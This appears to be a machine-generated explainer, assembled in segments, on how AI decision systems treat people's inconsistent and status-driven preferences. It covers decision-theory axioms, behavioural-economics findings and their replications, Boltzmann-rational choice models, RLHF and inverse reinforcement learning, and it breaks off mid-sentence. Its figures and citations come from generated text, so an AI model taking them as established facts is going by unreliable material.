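# Irrational and status-driven human preferences as a design target for AI decision systems

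## What counts as an irrational preference, and three ways a machine can treat one

Many AI systems work from people's preferences. Developers tune chatbots on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and a software assistant that handles somebody's money needs an estimate of what that person wants the money for. Engineers take their model of the person from economics and decision theory, in which she has a stable ranking of the possible outcomes and picks the one she ranks highest. Real people fit this model badly because their choices contradict one another. They also care, sometimes a great deal, about standing above other people. The model allows for this, but many critics think a machine should not serve it. A designer can ignore these features, represent them to work out what a person wants, or build them into the machine's own way of choosing.

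People commonly call both inconsistent and status-driven preferences irrational, but they raise different problems. When someone's choices contradict each other, a machine has no coherent target. If she wants above all to earn more than her brother-in-law, the target is clear, but it is unclear whether the machine should pursue it.

Ruth, an invented user, has both irrational and status-driven preferences. Her AI assistant manages her savings and does some of her shopping. It regularly offers her investments that amount to a coin toss between gaining 120 and losing 100, and she always refuses. At the start of each month she asks it to put 300 aside, and around the tenth she takes the money out and spends it. Last week she paid 900 for a watch, although she already owned a good one, because a colleague had come to work wearing one that cost 800.

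### Choice, preference, utility and welfare

A choice is an action, such as Ruth's buying the watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ruth prefers X to Y". Ruth can have a preference without being able to act on it. For example, she prefers winning a lottery to losing it, though nobody can offer her that choice. When she picks a savings account, her choice depends on what she believes about the account as well as on what she wants.

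In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice rather than by mental states. Under this approach, called revealed preference, someone prefers X to Y if they take X when they could have had Y. Under its basic consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who takes X when Y is available must not choose Y over X on another occasion when both are available. Most philosophers think instead that preferences are judgements that explain choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Samuelson's definition has an obvious appeal for anyone building a machine, because a machine can record choices.

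A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. In modern usage the numbers represent only the ranking, not amounts of pleasure, and the function exists only if the ranking is consistent. Welfare, by contrast, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers dispute whether it consists in material conditions, the satisfaction of wishes or state of mind. On any of these views, people's choices are an imperfect guide to their welfare, because they also choose out of concern for others or out of duty.

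### Three axioms and the money pump

Decision theorists define consistency by a short list of conditions, or axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person violates it if they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but are not indifferent either. Many philosophers doubt that a rational person must have an opinion on every such pair.

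Transitivity requires that if someone finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference one lump of sugar makes, and who chooses the cup with less sugar when two cups taste alike. She therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because it is sweeter. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign one lump a number both higher and lower than the number for three.

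Independence concerns gambles. If a person prefers A to B, she should still prefer A when someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers a sure 1 million dollars to a one-in-two chance of 3 million, yet prefers a one-in-three chance of 3 million to a two-in-three chance of 1 million. The later pair of gambles is just the earlier pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each side. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Her preference for the sure million means that

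u(1 million) > ½ u(3 million),

while her other preference means that ⅓ u(3 million) > ⅔ u(1 million), or

u(1 million) < ½ u(3 million).

No pair of numbers satisfies both. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone who meets these three conditions, together with a technical one about small probabilities, ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In experiments, plenty of people choose as Gustafsson's example describes, and many of them see nothing wrong with it on reflection.

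The usual argument for treating a cycle of preferences as a defect is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay 1 for any swap to something she prefers, and owns A. A trader offers her C for A plus 1, then B for C plus 1, then A for B plus 1, and she accepts each time. After three swaps she owns A again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the sequence.

Knowing the offers in advance may not protect her. Gustafsson grants that if she knows the whole sequence and reasons backwards from the end, she takes C and stops. But the trader can reorder his offers. He first asks for 1 to leave her alone with A. If she refuses, he will offer B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. She would accept the last offer because she prefers C to A. The offer before it is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So if she refuses to pay at the outset,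 she ends up with B, and she prefers A minus 1 to B. She therefore knowingly pays for something she already had. The argument still needs some premises, and critics contest one of them, that there is always a payment small enough for her to think the swap worth it, however much she has paid before. An assistant shopping for such a person has trouble even without a trader, because whichever of the three it buys, she prefers another.

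### Four senses of "irrational"

Preferences that form cycles or violate independence are inconsistent in the strict sense, because no single utility function can account for the resulting choices. People also use "inconsistent" for at least three other things.

One thing that can look like an irrational preference is a mistake of belief or calculation. If Ruth refuses the coin toss because she thinks the coin is loaded, or because she miscalculates the average gain, which is 10, her preferences may be perfectly rational. She would choose differently if the mistake were corrected. Some philosophers hold that criticizing such a choice means criticizing the belief, not the preference.

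Another kind of irrationality is failing to act on one's own plan. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. When the fiftieth day arrives, she takes the single apple. The standard economic model of patience rules this out because it divides the value of a good by the same factor, 1 + r, for every day of delay. If she prefers two apples a day later to one apple at any distance, she must prefer them at every distance. Ruth's savings follow the same pattern. Her ranking may be complete and transitive on the first of the month and again on the tenth, but the two rankings conflict. Anyone who calls the later choice the lapse is already siding with the earlier ranking. The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that all the stages of a life are equally parts of oneself, and on a view like his, discounting the wishes of one's future self may be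 no more irrational than discounting a stranger's.

Some preferences are consistent but criticised by other people, such as envy, spite and the wish for status. Decision theory in its usual form covers only whether a person's attitudes cohere, not whether she desires the right things, a restriction that goes back to David Hume's claim that reason alone cannot oppose a passion. A status-driven preference can therefore satisfy every axiom. Suppose Ruth assigns 2 to the outcome in which her watch is more expensive than her colleague's, 1 to a tie and 0 to the reverse, and ranks gambles by their average score. She can then compare any two outcomes, her ranking contains no cycle, and if two gambles share the same chance of some third outcome, that chance doesn't affect which she prefers. No trader can use her as a money pump. The same is true of a spiteful person whose utility rises as his neighbour's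 income falls.

This result depends on including the colleague in the description of each outcome. Suppose the assistant's records contain only "bought the 900 watch" and "kept the money". If Ruth keeps the money in a month when the colleague wears nothing special and buys the watch in another month, her recorded choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though her preferences have not changed. Adding the colleague to the description removes the violation. But Gustafsson points out that a theorist who may add anything to the description can make any sequence of choices consistent. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. Whether it is rational to care about a colleague's watch is a question about Ruth's values, and it cannot be answered from the axioms. The boundary between an inconsistent preference and an objectionable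 one is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest.

Critics who want to go further than Hume often appeal to what a person wants to want. A smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke, and Ruth may wish she didn't care about watches. If she has no such wish, this criticism doesn't apply to her.

### From a person to a policy

In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add the planner, which is whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy, including her biases. Suppose Ruth's reward is simply money, but her planner counts losses double. The coin toss then comes out at ½ × 120 − ½ × 200 = −40, instead of the +10 an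 undistorted planner would reach, so her policy is to refuse. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy, and it requires some assumption about the planner.

The commonest assumption, apart from perfect rationality, is that the person is Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better options more often, with random error. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of beta times its utility,

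P(option) = exp(β × u(option)) / sum of exp(β × u) over all options,

where beta sets the size of the error. Take two options with utilities 1 and 0. At beta 0 the person picks each half the time. At beta 1 she picks the better one with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%, and at beta 3 with probability 95%. As beta grows without limit she never errs. Only the product of beta and the gap in utility matters, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula from a principle of economy: among all the random ways of choosing that do well enough on average, it is the one that builds in no further assumption about the person.

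The formula cannot represent a person who reliably errs in one direction, because at any positive beta it assumes that people choose the better option more often. When Ruth refuses the coin toss all forty times, a machine that relies on the formula can only infer that the toss has negative value to her, and each further refusal strengthens that inference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, also uses the formula. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward function that makes those choices as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula, then train the model to produce outputs that the function scores highly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers commonly leave beta at 1; in a known variant, they assume that people follow the formula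 in 90% of cases and answer at random in the rest.

### Three treatments

A designer who assumes that people are rational takes their choices to show what they want, apart from some noise. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms make some form of this assumption, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting beta too high, and so assuming too little noise, was especially harmful, while estimating beta from people's behaviour made up for many systematic biases. That remedy must have a limit, because a low beta makes the machine give less weight to people's choices without showing which way they err. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) goes further and concludes that if the Boltzmann model fails to explain behaviour even when the reward is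 known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

A designer who models the bias builds it into the planner and then infers the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model a range of biases this way in *Human irrationality*. For loss aversion, they pass every reward through a distorting function before the simulated person plans. Another setting, at its extreme, produces a person who takes only the immediate reward. They also note that planning with distorted rewards is equivalent to planning rationally for a different reward function. Ruth's refusals are therefore equally consistent with her wanting money but overweighting losses and with her really minding a loss of 100 more than she would enjoy a gain of 120.

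A machine imitates a bias when it chooses as the biased person would. It can copy her policy without working out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann write that engineers often prefer to learn a reward function instead when the machine must outperform people, work in new surroundings or be interpretable.

Applied to Ruth, the treatments come out roughly as follows.

| | She refuses the coin toss | She takes her savings back out | She buys the watch |
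|---|---|---|---|
| **Assume she is rational** | Keep her money in cash | Stop setting money aside | Look for other ways to put her ahead of the colleague |
| **Model the bias** | Recommend the investment, on the theory that she overweights losses | Make withdrawals slower, on the theory that she is breaking her own plan | No change, unless the designer has classed the wish for rank as a bias |
| **Imitate the bias** | Refuse such investments for her | Spend her savings around the tenth | Buy a dearer watch whenever the colleague does |

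An assistant that takes Ruth to be rational and one that imitates her will often act alike in familiar situations but differ in new ones. If a second-hand dealer offers a more impressive watch for 400, an assistant that has inferred that she wants rank will buy it, whereas one that copies her habits may well go back to the shop and pay 900. A designer who models biases has to decide beforehand which of Ruth's tendencies are errors and which are things she wants. The need for this decision is clear with the watch but partly hidden with the gamble and the savings. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it can't be learned from watching Ruth, however long one watches.

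## Inconsistent choices in behavioural economics

Experiments since the 1950s suggest that many contradictions in people's choices are common and follow a consistent direction, so an experimenter can predict them. The Boltzmann formula, which treats them as random noise, may therefore be inadequate. This work became the core of behavioural economics, the branch of economics that uses psychology to explain how people make decisions. Some of its famous results have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments, so designers need to know which results have held up before building them into a model of the user.

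### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which he expected sensible people to violate the independence axiom. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller sums for their 1979 article *Prospect Theory*. The payoffs were hypothetical and in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. The two problems are easiest to follow as draws from 100 numbered tickets. People chose between A and B in the first problem and between C and D in the second.

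| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 | 18% |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who prefers B to A and ranks gambles by expected utility must have

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), and therefore 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

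If she also prefers C to D, then

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

No utility function is consistent with choosing both B in the first problem and C in the second, however cautious or bold the person is. The two problems differ only in tickets 35 to 100, which pay 2,400 under either option in the first problem and nothing under either option in the second. Independence requires that a shared outcome like this not affect the choice. The contradiction also occurs within individuals, since 61% of the respondents chose both B and C.

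Training in finance does not seem to remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two choices of the same structure, with payoffs of up to $75,000 that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. The most common pair of answers, given by 53%, violated independence. So did the most common pair among 98 Stanford students betting on a football match, a tenth of whom received real money. These results also count against the explanation that people choose to avoid regretting the option they turned down. The best-known theory of regret predicts no violation when both options depend on the same event, as they did here.

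### Choosing and pricing

The Allais choices violate an axiom about gambles, while preference reversals cast doubt on the more basic assumption that a person has a single ranking of the options, regardless of how they are asked for it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. The P bet in each pair offered a high probability of a small win, and the $ bet a low probability of a large one. In one pair that later experimenters used, the P bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning 4 dollars and otherwise loses 1 dollar, for an average payoff of 3.86 dollars. The $ bet gives 11 chances in 36 of winning 16 dollars and otherwise loses 1.50, for an average of 3.85. Subjects first chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the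 173 subjects put the higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. Two further experiments varied whether people named buying or selling prices and whether they played for real money.

Economists suspected that these reversals came from careless answers to unimportant questions. Grether and Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979, reprinted 2012), set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They paid one group according to its answers and gave another a flat fee. To elicit prices, they used a procedure in which subjects do best by stating their true price. The subject names her lowest selling price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. She sells at that offer if it is at least her price and otherwise plays the bet. Among flat-fee subjects who had chosen the P bet, 56% of the prices reversed the choice,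 compared with 70% among subjects paid according to their answers. Reversals in the other direction ran at 10 to 13%. Paying subjects according to their answers therefore did not remove reversals, though some later theorists doubt that this way of counting can show that it made them more frequent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the pattern to how people price bets. People start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, similarly argued that payoffs weigh more heavily when people answer in money than when they choose. On this account, most reversals come from overpricing the $ bet and few from real cycles of preference.

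Someone whose preferences reverse in this way can lose money. Suppose she owns the $ bet, prefers the P bet in a straight choice, and would buy or sell the P bet at 4 and the $ bet at 6. A trader swaps her $ bet for the P bet, buys the P bet from her for 4 and sells her the $ bet for 6. She owns the $ bet again but has lost 2. Repetition and competition seem to make reversals less common. Reversals persisted through Grether and Plott's changes of method, as Collins and James (2015) note, but later market experiments reduced them. In Cox and Grether (1993), *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, people who priced bets alone and people who priced them in an auction gave similar answers in the first round and different ones by the fifth. Subjects also reversed less often when both tasks were choices. Other market experiments have removed one anomaly and created another, so experience does not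 always make choices consistent. A machine that asks someone what she would pay for two investments may get a different ranking from one that asks which she would rather have.

### Decoys and anchors

Adding an option that nobody wants can also change a choice. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto took pairs of products and added a third that was worse on every count than one of them but not the other. The share of people choosing the product that beat this decoy rose by about nine percentage points on average. Dan Ariely reports a larger shift in *Predictably Irrational* (2008), based on a subscription offer from *The Economist*. Of 100 business students, 16 chose web access for 59 dollars, 84 chose print and web for 125, and none chose print alone for 125. When he removed the print-only option and asked another 100 students, 68 chose web access and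 32 chose the combined subscription.

The share of people choosing the combined subscription rose from 32% to 84% when the useless offer appeared beside it. The Boltzmann formula cannot reproduce this rise at any value of beta, because each added option adds a positive term to the denominator, which lowers the probability of every existing option.

It is still unclear how general the decoy effect is. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described products with numbers in a table, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the product. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber and his co-authors replied that the effect requires people to notice that one option beats the decoy and to have no firm preference already. These conditions limit the effect, but online lists of prices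 and ratings may well meet them.

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number influences a judgement. Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known experiment on anchoring and prices in 2003. They showed 55 business students at MIT six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. The randomised procedure again rewarded honest answers. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of 56 dollars for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered 16. Yet nearly everyone priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because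 the students agreed on the order of the products, while the general level of their prices depended on their social security digits.

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects or none. A Swedish team repeated the design in 2010 and found a smaller effect, which was weaker still among people who scored well on a test of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no effect in 2012, and a large 2020 experiment with a bottle of wine and an openly random price found none. A 2021 meta-analysis of many studies still reports a moderate overall effect of anchors on prices. Anchoring probably depends on whether people can take the number as a hint about the item's value. The threefold difference in the MIT data is a poor guide to the usual effect of a random number.

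### Present bias

Ruth's savings involve a conflict between her choices at different times. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta model, in which the value of a stream of rewards, seen from today, is

u(today) + β × [δ u(in 1 day) + δ² u(in 2 days) + δ³ u(in 3 days) + …].

Delta measures ordinary patience: the value of a reward is multiplied by delta for each further day of delay. Beta, which is unrelated to the beta in the Boltzmann formula, is an extra reduction applied once to every reward that is not immediate. When beta is 1, this is the standard model, and a person whose beta is below 1 has present bias.

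Suppose a person has a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, with utility counted in money. If she is offered 100 today or 120 tomorrow, she values the first at 100 and the second at 0.7 × 120 = 84, so she takes the 100. If both rewards are 30 days further away, she values the 100 on day 30 at 70 and the 120 on day 31 at 84, so she plans to wait for the 120. But when day 30 arrives, the 100 is immediate and she takes it, even though nothing but time has passed since she made her plan.

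The standard model can explain the first choice only by extreme impatience. To prefer 100 today to 120 tomorrow, she would need a daily discount factor below 100/120, or 0.833. Compounded over 30 days, that factor shrinks to about 0.004, so 100 received in a month would be worth less than 0.5 to her today. Anyone who saves at all is very unlikely to be that impatient.

Some people expect to change their minds about saving and guard against it. In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered clients of a Philippine bank an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. 28% of them opened the account, even though it paid no extra interest and a consistent saver would have no reason to want the lock.

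A beta of 0.7 implies a stronger present bias than most experiments have measured. In 2021 Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer pooled 220 estimates from one type of experiment and found an average between 0.95 and 0.97. Most of those experiments used money, which is a questionable test because a person can receive a payment today and spend it next month. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found a beta of about 0.97 for money and about 0.9 when the same students divided up tedious work over time. If Ruth behaves like those students, a model fitted to her choices about payments will understate the bias in her choices about effort.

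### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices like those in the Allais problem, and revised it in 1992. It has become the standard formal description of choice under risk in behavioural economics, and AI developers have built it into training objectives for language models. Unlike expected utility theory, it assumes that people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth, and that they replace probabilities with decision weights.

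The value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent below 1 means that each further unit matters less, so the step from 100 to 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, which economists write as lambda. For probabilities the formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with gamma 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones: a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.055, and a 99% chance a weight of 0.91.

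Consider a coin toss that wins 100 or loses 60. Its average payoff is ½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = +20. Taking the probabilities at face value, its prospect value is

½ × 100^0.88 − ½ × 2.25 × 60^0.88 = ½ × 57.5 − ½ × 82.6 = −12.5,

so the person refuses. Decision weights make little difference here, lowering the result to about −13.3. Ruth's toss, 120 against 100, comes out at −31.

The weights explain the choices in the Allais problem. In the 1992 version, the weight of the best outcome is w of its probability, and the weight of each lower gain is the increase in w when its probability is added to that of all better outcomes. Moving from a 99% chance of winning something to certainty adds 0.088 to w, whereas moving from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005, about seventeen times less. Ticket 34 therefore matters a great deal in the first problem and hardly at all in the second, and the formula predicts what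 most respondents chose, B over A and C over D.

Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure amounts in three hour-long sessions each. In the median answers, a 5% chance of winning $100 was worth $14 in cash, and a 95% chance was worth $78. With losses the pattern reversed. A 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance was only as bad as a sure loss of $84. People thus seek risk when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoid it when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of this pattern.

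Loss aversion is visible in the same data without any formula. To accept a coin toss that might lose 100, the median student wanted a possible win of 202. In another task, students compared a toss between losing 20 and winning 50 with a toss that might lose 50. They wanted the second toss to offer a prize of 112, which is 62 more for risking an extra 30. When the experimenters added 70 to every fixed amount, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted only 29 more, although the worst outcomes still differed by 30. It is hard to explain why so small a shift changed their answers this much if people care only about final wealth.

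### Repeating the experiments

The 1979 questions were purely hypothetical, and the students in the 1992 experiment received a flat 25 dollars whatever they chose. This raised the worry that people might choose differently if their choices affected their pay. Tversky and Kahneman replied that all the main violations had also appeared in experiments with real payments. A larger worry was whether the original results would replicate, since other celebrated results in psychology had not.

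Most of the 1979 findings behind prospect theory have been replicated. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 between-question comparisons that underpin the theory. The preference for certainty behind the Allais choices appeared in every country. However, about three-quarters of the individual effects were smaller than in 1979, and the claim that attitudes to risk reverse between gains and losses held up least well. The questions were still hypothetical, so the study could not show that people choose this way with their own money.

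The Allais pattern appears to depend on details that Kahneman and Tversky happened to choose. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko pooled 81 experiments in 2022 and found that the pattern is likely when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle payoff is close to the highest, as 2,400 is to 2,500. It tends to reverse under some other conditions. A designer therefore cannot safely assume that a decision weight from one kind of gamble applies to another.

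The most widely used estimate of loss aversion in prospect theory is 2.25, but a more recent estimate is slightly lower. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In their working version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), the median was 1.69, and 94% of the estimates were above 1, meaning that losses count for more than gains. The working version also describes a smaller analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, who used the raw data from 17 articles and arrived at 1.31.

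These differences are large enough to change what a machine predicts. With the exponent kept at 0.88, a coin toss that wins 100 or loses 60 has a value of −7.1 at a lambda of 1.955, so the person still refuses it. At a lambda of 1.31, the value is +4.7 and she accepts. The predicted choice switches at a lambda of 1.57, well inside the range of published estimates.

Average loss aversion may also describe few actual people. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) classed around half of the roughly 3,000 people in a representative US survey as loss tolerant, with a lambda below 1. In the simplest test, people could accept or refuse a coin toss that won 10 dollars or lost 12. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Eighty-seven experts had predicted 30% for the representative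 sample. A general love of gambling does not explain the result, since only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of 15 dollars to a sure 5.90.

Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found more loss aversion because they mostly studied students. Some of those researchers also never offered gambles that lose money on average, which are the only kind that can reveal a strongly loss-tolerant person. Chapman and colleagues do not think their finding refutes prospect theory, since loss-averse and loss-tolerant people both treat gains and losses differently. But the finding is a problem for building the figure of 2.25 into an assistant for the general public, because for perhaps half of American users the assistant would correct for the opposite of the bias they have.

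### Whether the choices are errors

People who break the axioms may not be making a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that the preference reversals they found need not be called irrational, and some theorists defend many biases as reasonable ways to save mental effort. The longest dispute over this question concerns the Allais problem.

In 1952, Allais put his problem to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice relied on a version of the independence axiom. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, recounts how Savage made choices that violated his own theory and then persuaded himself that he had made an error. In the table of tickets, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. So, he reasoned, only tickets 1 to 34 should matter, and on those tickets A is the same as C and B is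 the same as D. Allais, however, thought it perfectly reasonable to pay something for certainty. In the first problem, someone who picks A and draws ticket 34 has given up a sure 2,400, whereas in the second she would probably have won nothing whichever option she picked.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 subjects an Allais problem. Subjects who violated Savage's axiom then read his argument for it, those who obeyed it read Allais's argument against it, and all of them chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. If Savage was right that such violations are simply mistakes, more of the subjects who made them should have changed their answers.

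The study provided limited evidence because it had only 29 subjects and used imaginary money, but a later version with 147 paid subjects at the University of Osnabrück produced a similar result. About 41% violated the axiom before reading an argument, and about the same share did afterwards. Of those who read Savage's argument, 53% changed to obey the axiom, and of those who read Allais's, 36% changed to the pattern he defended. Violations at first went in both directions about equally, but in the second round 50 subjects followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the opposite one, which nobody had defended. People seem to give up violations that they cannot justify and keep, or even adopt, those that they can.

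In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked people which general principles their choices should follow, and 83% picked the one at stake here. Three-quarters of these people then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% dropped the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck read this as evidence that violations are mostly mistakes, although the other half left the conflict unresolved. Part of the disagreement with Slovic and Tversky may come from how the question was asked, since a principle that sounds compelling in the abstract can become less appealing when people are offered a sure 2,400.

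Loss aversion is also hard to classify as an error or a real preference. In Chapman and colleagues' survey, it was more common among people who scored high on cognitive ability, which would be odd if it were simply a failure to think. Anchoring and decoy effects are more likely to be errors, since few people would defend paying more for a keyboard because of their social security number. An assistant unsure how to interpret Ruth's refusals could explain the arithmetic of the coin toss and ask her to choose again, but the Osnabrück result suggests her second answer would depend partly on which argument it had shown her.

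## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what an irrational person wants

Watching Ruth is a worse way to learn what she wants than asking her, though asking has problems too. Her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Many combinations of wants and mistakes would produce the same behaviour, and watching her for longer doesn't narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann gave a short proof of this. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, but that claim is less secure.

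### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and the machine searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person being observed chooses perfectly. Even under that assumption, many reward functions fit any given policy.

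Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that adding a constant to all of a rational person's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change her behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes represent the same wants as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is equal for every outcome is also consistent with any behaviour, since a person who cares about nothing has no reason to choose one action over another.

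Observing people in new situations can resolve other ambiguities. If Ruth always walks to work through the park, she may like the park or merely want the shortest route. Her choice on a day when the park route is longer would help show which. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely design the surroundings needs only a few experiments to recover a rational agent's reward function, apart from the harmless differences.

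A subtler ambiguity arises when people plan ahead. Take any function h that gives a number to each situation s, and change the reward for taking action a there to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (average of h over the next situations) − h(s),

where δ is the daily discount factor. Along any path, the h added at one step cancels against the h subtracted at the next. In the long run only −h of the starting situation remains, and nothing the person does can alter that. She therefore behaves identically under r and r′. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the same problem in economics: without further restrictions, choices do not reveal a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs all together. For people who choose with Boltzmann-style randomness, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch offer a solution, which is to observe the same rewards under two discount factors or in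 sufficiently different surroundings.

### Two unknowns and one observation

These solutions assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption, but their observer knows the surroundings perfectly and knows Ruth's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It must split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with her behaviour.

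The first part of their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. The second part is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. Ruth's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and rules out only the planners that could never produce it. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell what the first number is.

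Suppose Ruth's only decision is whether to accept the coin toss, and she always refuses. At least four accounts fit.

| Reading of Ruth | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting | How she chooses | What an assistant pursuing her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing and acts by rote | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the rewards | Either, since nothing matters to her |
| Wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Refuse |
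| Wants the opposite and always fails | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Accept |
| Wants money but overweights losses | 0 | 10 on average | Counts losses double, then takes the higher total | Accept |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three readings degenerate. An observer can construct them for any behaviour by giving a reward of 0 to everything, 1 to whatever the person does, or −1 to whatever she does. Since all four readings predict that Ruth will refuse, no experiment on her choices can tell them apart. The choice of reading matters for a machine that acts on her behalf, but not for one that only predicts or copies her.

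### How much a wrong guess can cost

The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret for machines whose reward signal may be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a machine that doesn't know a person's planner. For any policy π the machine follows,

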